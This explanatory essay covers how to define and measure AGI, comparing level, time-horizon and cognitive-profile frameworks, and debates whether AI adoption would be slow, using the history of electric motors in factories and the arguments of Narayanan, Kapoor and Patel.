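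### Are critics moving the goalposts?

In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Steve Newman describes how tests of AI tend to lose their standing:

1. Somebody proposes a test that seems to have no mechanical solution, so that only an intelligent machine could pass it.
2. Somebody else writes a program that passes.
3. Because people understand how the program works, they decide that the test didn't require intelligence after all.
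4. Everyone returns to the first step, amid complaints about moving goalposts.

The third step contains a bad argument and a good one. The bad argument is that a process isn't intelligent if we understand it. McDermott was right to reject this, because people won't become less intelligent if neuroscientists one day explain exactly how they play chess. The good argument is that the program passed without having the ability the test was supposed to detect. Deep Blue won without any general ability to reason, so it made sense to stop using chess to test for that ability.

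After a system passes a test, a critic can reasonably propose a new one if she can name an ability the system still lacks and say how to test for it. If she objects only after each success and never says what would change her mind, no result could prove her wrong. Criteria written in advance help distinguish the two kinds of critic. Marcus had already committed to ten tasks, so he can reject Astra's benchmark scores without changing his standard.

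People who believe AGI is near have changed its definition too, usually in ways that make AGI easier to reach without any improvement in AI. Common definitions first dropped physical work. Science News describes a further narrowing, from anything a person can do at a computer to most "economically valuable" computer work.

Disputes about the definition of AGI may also have become more common because the differences now matter. One comparison is to friends driving to a distant city, who don't need to agree on a neighbourhood until they get close and have to choose an exit. In 1997, two researchers could both work towards AGI without settling whether it had to be able to drive or remember last week's conversation, because no machine came close to meeting either definition. Today's systems can solve research-level mathematics problems and still lose money running a shop, so whether they count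 as AGI depends on the definition.

The comparison explains why people would argue more about AGI as it gets closer, but the arguments don't show that it is close. People also disagree about what the Second Coming of Christ would look like, and few would take that as a sign that it is about to happen. Because AGI is a vague concept, people are likely to disagree about it whether or not it is close, so their disagreement is weak evidence either way.

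### Levels and time limits

Several researchers have replaced the single threshold with a scale or a profile. Morris and colleagues rate a system's performance against people who have the relevant skill, and separately record whether it is narrow or general. Their examples date from 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
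| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

This explains how Deep Blue can be exceptional at chess without being any closer to AGI. The framework also focuses on what a system can do rather than how it does it or whether anyone uses it, so the definition excludes the share of the web written by AI and job losses in the game industry. Morris and colleagues still want tests to resemble tasks that people value in real life, and they require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not essential.

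To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a standard set of tasks for checking this. Todd notes that the 2025 update of their paper, which came before the models of 2026, still placed AI at "emerging".

In 2023, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed a scale based on time. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each. A one-second AGI would recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would write short articles and do most individual tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI could found a start-up or supervise a large project. Ngo chose time because staying coherent over a long task is hard for people and harder for language models, whose situation becomes less like their training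 as the task goes on. He also extends the scale to groups, and defines superintelligence as a system that could beat all 8 billion people working together for a year.

At the time, Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs. Progress since then has been uneven. By February 2026, a model was beating professionals more often than not on GDPval's seven-hour office tasks. In November, the best system still failed most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, which are typically somewhat longer. This suggests a *t* of about a working day for research and writing and less for design and video, so the answer for "most cognitive tasks" depends on how many tasks of each kind one includes.

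### Cognitive profiles

Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their "AGI score" gives 10% each to ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities vary together in people. They exclude physical skills, and they reject profit as a measure because narrow products such as the iPhone can earn billions.

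| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

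These scores are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since then. But the zero for storing new memories still matters, because Astra also loses what it has learned when a session ends.

The total score can mislead by hiding a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could gain nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would fix this, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, hiding all the progress between them. The researchers sensibly recommend reporting all ten scores.

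*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system must act on its own initiative or only perform well on tasks it is given. A system could perform well on assigned tasks and still be unable to run a project.

DeepMind's 2026 framework uses ten faculties too. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For each faculty, evaluators give the same tasks to the system and a large sample of people, then report the percentage of people the system beats.

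DeepMind's earlier levels compared AI with adults who had the relevant skill, but the newer comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Comparison with this group would be far too easy a test for a job such as programming, because, as Todd points out, employers hire specialists, not random people. The sample makes more sense for faculties such as attention and memory, which are not occupations.

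Beating the median person in all ten faculties would still be a demanding standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in every one. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the actual share would be higher, but most people would still fail. A system could therefore fail too and be as generally capable as many adults.

Nobody can yet fill in a complete profile with much confidence, because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In March 2026, Google DeepMind launched a hackathon alongside *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* to get outside researchers to build such tests.

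## Could AGI arrive before the milestones are met?

Yes, a system could match skilled people at most cognitive work for years before it transformed an industry, because companies would still have to build products around it, satisfy regulators and reorganise their staff. American factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power. But AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself, so a long period without major changes in industry would be evidence that it hadn't arrived, though a single year would be very weak evidence.

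### From an able system to a changed industry

Suppose an AI system can assess home insurance claims as well as a skilled claims handler. Several things still have to happen before it changes the insurance industry:

1. The system has to be reliable, even when claimants try to trick it.
2. It has to cost less than a handler, counting the time people spend checking its decisions.
3. Somebody has to build a product that connects it to the insurer's records, payments and phone lines.
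4. Regulators have to let software refuse a claim.
5. Somebody has to accept liability when it wrongly refuses to pay for a burnt-down house.
6. The insurer has to reorganise its work, for example by moving handlers to disputed claims.
7. Customers have to accept a machine's decisions.

Companies can work on several of these at once, but any one can delay the rest. These mostly delay outcome milestones. A capability milestone needs only a demonstration, but companies may have little reason to build a system that could give one, as with Level 5 cars.

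Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ in reliability. Suppose each gets 90% of insurance claims right. One fails only on flood damage, so the insurer can send those claims to people and automate the rest. The other fails unpredictably, so somebody has to check every claim. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and their coauthors propose measuring reliability separately because it has lagged behind accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

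In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), Steve Newman suggests that one sign of reliability would be businesses letting a language model talk to upset customers and decide on refunds, with no more oversight than human staff get. He thought a model at the time might believe a customer who claimed to be a wizard whose spell compelled it to pay.

### Electric motors in factories

The best-known example of slow adoption is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990). Computers were spreading at the time, but productivity growth was weak, and David pointed out that electricity had once followed the same pattern. The table combines his dates with figures from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

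| Year | Electricity in American factories |
|---|---|
| 1881 | First central power stations open |
| 1883 | Probable first use of an electric motor to drive factory machinery |
| 1889 | Motors supply about 0.3% of the power that drives machinery |
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected them to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor worked as it had before.

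Manufacturers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came when they put a motor on every machine and got rid of the shafts. Engineers could then design lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order the product reached them, and repair one section while the others kept running. Workers could start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts, as History News Network explains.

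Few owners would tear down a working factory to get these benefits, so the new design spread mainly when firms built new plants in the 1920s. David and Wright found that from 1919 to 1929, manufacturing output grew by more than 5% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it, after about three decades of growth below 1%. Electricity was one cause. Another was that employers had more reason to use labour well, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages had risen sharply. David linked about half of the acceleration to the new motors.

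More recent research suggests that the gains weren't slow everywhere. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, in counties near early hydroelectric stations and in counties further away. Near the stations, productivity in the power-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. Those industries also changed their mix of workers and machines within ten years of getting electricity. The paper concludes that the benefits came slowly nationally but quickly wherever power was cheap. Electricity may not have been worth much yet in most places.

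This makes the electric motor a weaker precedent for decades of delay than it first appears. An AI system can reach any office with an internet connection, so nobody has to wait for a power station to open nearby. The finding is also a reason to look for AI's early effects where it is most useful, because a national average can hide them. But companies still have to redesign their work, and an insurer's departments and procedures can last longer than a factory building.

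### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor went further in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, arguing that even a genuine AGI would have no sudden effect on the economy. They say the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and it affected the war almost at once. They expect the arrival of AGI to be neither as obvious nor as immediate in its effects.

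They start from the claim that AI's abilities improve without passing any especially important threshold. The economic effects depend on adoption, which took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. Companies have to develop useful products, train staff and change how they work, while governments and the public settle on laws and norms. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%. It was remarkable because it continued for decades.

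Jotwell illustrates the distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion with legal work. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Testing the model therefore provides little evidence about the later stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a talk on the same theme, Narayanan points out that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

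Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect. If AGI is defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, whether a system qualifies depends as much on the state of the world as on the system. For example, however capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't and won't do. A company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore gives businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

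They are right that a declaration by itself changes little, and the reaction to OpenAI's declaration in September 2026 fits their view. But they go too far in calling it absurd to test in a laboratory whether AI outperforms people at their jobs. The Remote Labor Index already does part of this for freelance projects. It can't show whether an AI would be a good colleague, but it measures ability without waiting for anyone to adopt the system.

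The two also admit an important exception. If AI could improve itself without limit, its abilities might jump and some effects could be sudden, so they want early warning systems for such self-improvement. They consider this a separate question from AGI, because a system could meet a definition of AGI and still be far from improving itself without limit.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, a missing outcome is very weak evidence that AGI doesn't exist. The game industry could look much the same for ten years after AGI arrived.

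### Could AGI speed up its own adoption?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the strongest case against this view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he calls slow diffusion an excuse for the models' lack of abilities. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that AGI could join an economy immediately by doing whatever skilled, enterprising immigrants do.

Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to hire than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring people is risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, but a company that had already vetted one copy of an AI could start another without that risk. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he expects companies would spend trillions on AI that could replace them. He sees their much lower spending today as evidence that current models aren't AGI.

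Todd argues that electricity may be the wrong comparison because most technologies are tools that make people more productive, whereas a system that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but AGI could write the software that connects it to an insurer's records, train the staff and plan the reorganisation of the claims department. It could also help found a new insurer with no old departments to reorganise, much as the manufacturers who built new plants in the 1920s could leave out the shafts.

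The comparison with immigrants has limits, though. A foreign surgeon usually can't operate on the day she arrives, because she needs a licence. AGI could fill in the application, but it couldn't grant itself the licence. An immigrant can also sign a contract and answer for her mistakes in court, while an AI system needs a person or company to do this for it. AGI might also be scarce at first. Patel imagines billions of AI workers, but if the available chips could run only two million, those workers would be a small addition to a world workforce of billions.

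Patel's reply is therefore strongest for remote work that requires no licence, provided the system can do nearly all of it. If an AI does 90% of every job, every job still needs a person, and the employer has to rearrange the work between that person and the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this slow kind of adoption.

### What would separate the two views?

A short wait can't settle the disagreement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI exists, and she is watching for one industry to change. She expects that the change would still be missing a year later 80% of the time with AGI and 95% of the time without it. By Bayes' rule in odds form, its absence changes the odds from 0.25 to

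0.25 × (0.80 / 0.95) ≈ 0.21,

so her estimate falls only from 20% to about 17%.

The two sides disagree about how quickly the 80% would fall over time. Patel would expect a steep drop, so several years without any change would be strong evidence against AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the figure to stay high for decades, so those years would be only weak evidence against it.

Each side can also explain away what the other sees as a problem. Patel can say that any system that hasn't transformed the economy isn't AGI yet, while Narayanan and Kapoor can say of any delay that adoption takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor have noticed this kind of problem. In AI as Normal Technology, the newer version of the newsletter, they write that rival worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them, and that one disappointing product shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

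To separate the views, researchers would have to establish what a system can do before looking at how many people use it. They could proceed in three steps:

1. Choose work with few outside barriers, such as freelance projects that need no licence and that clients buy one at a time.
2. Test AI systems on new projects until one system matches professionals on at least 95% of them, at a lower total cost that includes checking.
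3. Record what share of such work clients give to AI in each year after that.

If clients gave AI most of the work within two years, Patel would be right that AI's lack of ability had been the main obstacle. If AI was still doing less than a quarter of it after ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that adoption is slow even where there are few barriers. The thresholds are debatable, but both sides could agree on them in advance.

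We can't yet measure how long AI takes to be widely used for remote work once it can do that work, because even the best system still failed most of the Remote Labor Index's projects in November 2026. Today's limited use of AI for this work is consistent both with the view that AGI could arrive before the milestones are met and with the view that it couldn't.

### Jobs that leave the market

The third step is harder than it looks because clients stop advertising a job to freelancers once AI can do it cheaply, an effect Newman calls self-pollution.

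Suppose clients always have 100 jobs advertised on a freelance website, and AI can do 20 of them. Over the next year, the clients learn to do those 20 with AI and replace them on the website with 20 harder jobs that AI can't do. A better model then comes out that can do 40 of the original 100 jobs but none of the harder ones. Since 20 of those 40 are no longer advertised, the new model can do only 20 of the 100 jobs on offer. The same thing happens in the second year.

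| When a new model comes out | Original 100 jobs it can do | Original jobs still advertised | Newer jobs advertised | Advertised jobs it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| After one year | 40 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| After two years | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

AI's ability on the original jobs has tripled, but anyone who looked only at the website would report no progress in two years.

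One remedy is to keep the original list. The Remote Labor Index does this, so its score can rise as AI improves. But a fixed list gradually stops representing the work that clients pay for, and solutions may leak into the training data for new models. Newman considered freezing a set of requests from public software projects but decided it was impractical, partly because a frozen set can't include the people who judge whether a fix is acceptable.

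David Glazer, who commented on Newman's essay, suggested instead measuring the share of completed requests that AI handled without human help. In the example, AI does 20 jobs in the first year while freelancers do the 100 on the website, so its share is 17%. In the second year it does 40 and its share rises to 29%. This measure correctly rises as AI does more work, but it reflects all the AI tools in use and can't show what one new model can do. Researchers would also need clients' own records, because the jobs that AI took over no longer appear on the website.

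Changes in price cause a similar problem for definitions based on economic value. Suppose AI does 60 of 100 jobs for $2 each, and people do the other 40 for $200 each. AI does 60% of the jobs but earns only about 1.5% of the money. If "economically valuable" means whatever people currently pay a lot for, AI could keep taking over valuable work without doing most of the work that still counts as valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same mechanism to argue against sudden mass unemployment. As automated tasks become cheap, they expect people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do.

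Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming the work and fixing its value at the start, for example "most of the work that people did for pay in 2025, at 2025 wages".

### Does AGI need a body?

Older ideas of machine intelligence often included physical work. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight, according to Scientific American. Of the four modern definitions Todd compares, only OpenAI's covers physical tasks. But it requires AI to be better than people at only "most" economically valuable work, so a system without a body could meet it if desk work made up more than half of the total.

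Under these definitions, a system shouldn't fail just because nobody has connected it to a robot. A paralysed mathematician can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. She knows what a kettle is for and could tell someone else what to do.

But the lack of a body doesn't explain every failure at physical tasks. Patel argues that robotics is basically a problem of algorithms, because people need very little training to do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. If a person can wash dishes through a robot's cameras and arms, the hardware is good enough. An AI that can't learn to do the same must fall short in perception, planning or learning, which are cognitive abilities.

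This suggests a fairer version of the coffee test. A judge would give a person and an AI system the same robot, camera pictures and few hours of practice, then have each use the robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. If neither succeeded, the robot would probably be at fault. If the person succeeded and the AI didn't, the result would count against the claim that the AI learns as well as people do, even under a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work. Developers would have to disclose the system's earlier robot training beforehand, since a model that had already practised in thousands of kitchens wouldn't be showing quick learning.

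The same comparison works for driving, with a remote-control car on a closed track. The judge can give a kitchen robot an hour to finish, but a car can't pause in traffic. A failure caused only by slow reactions would therefore be poor evidence that the system couldn't think.
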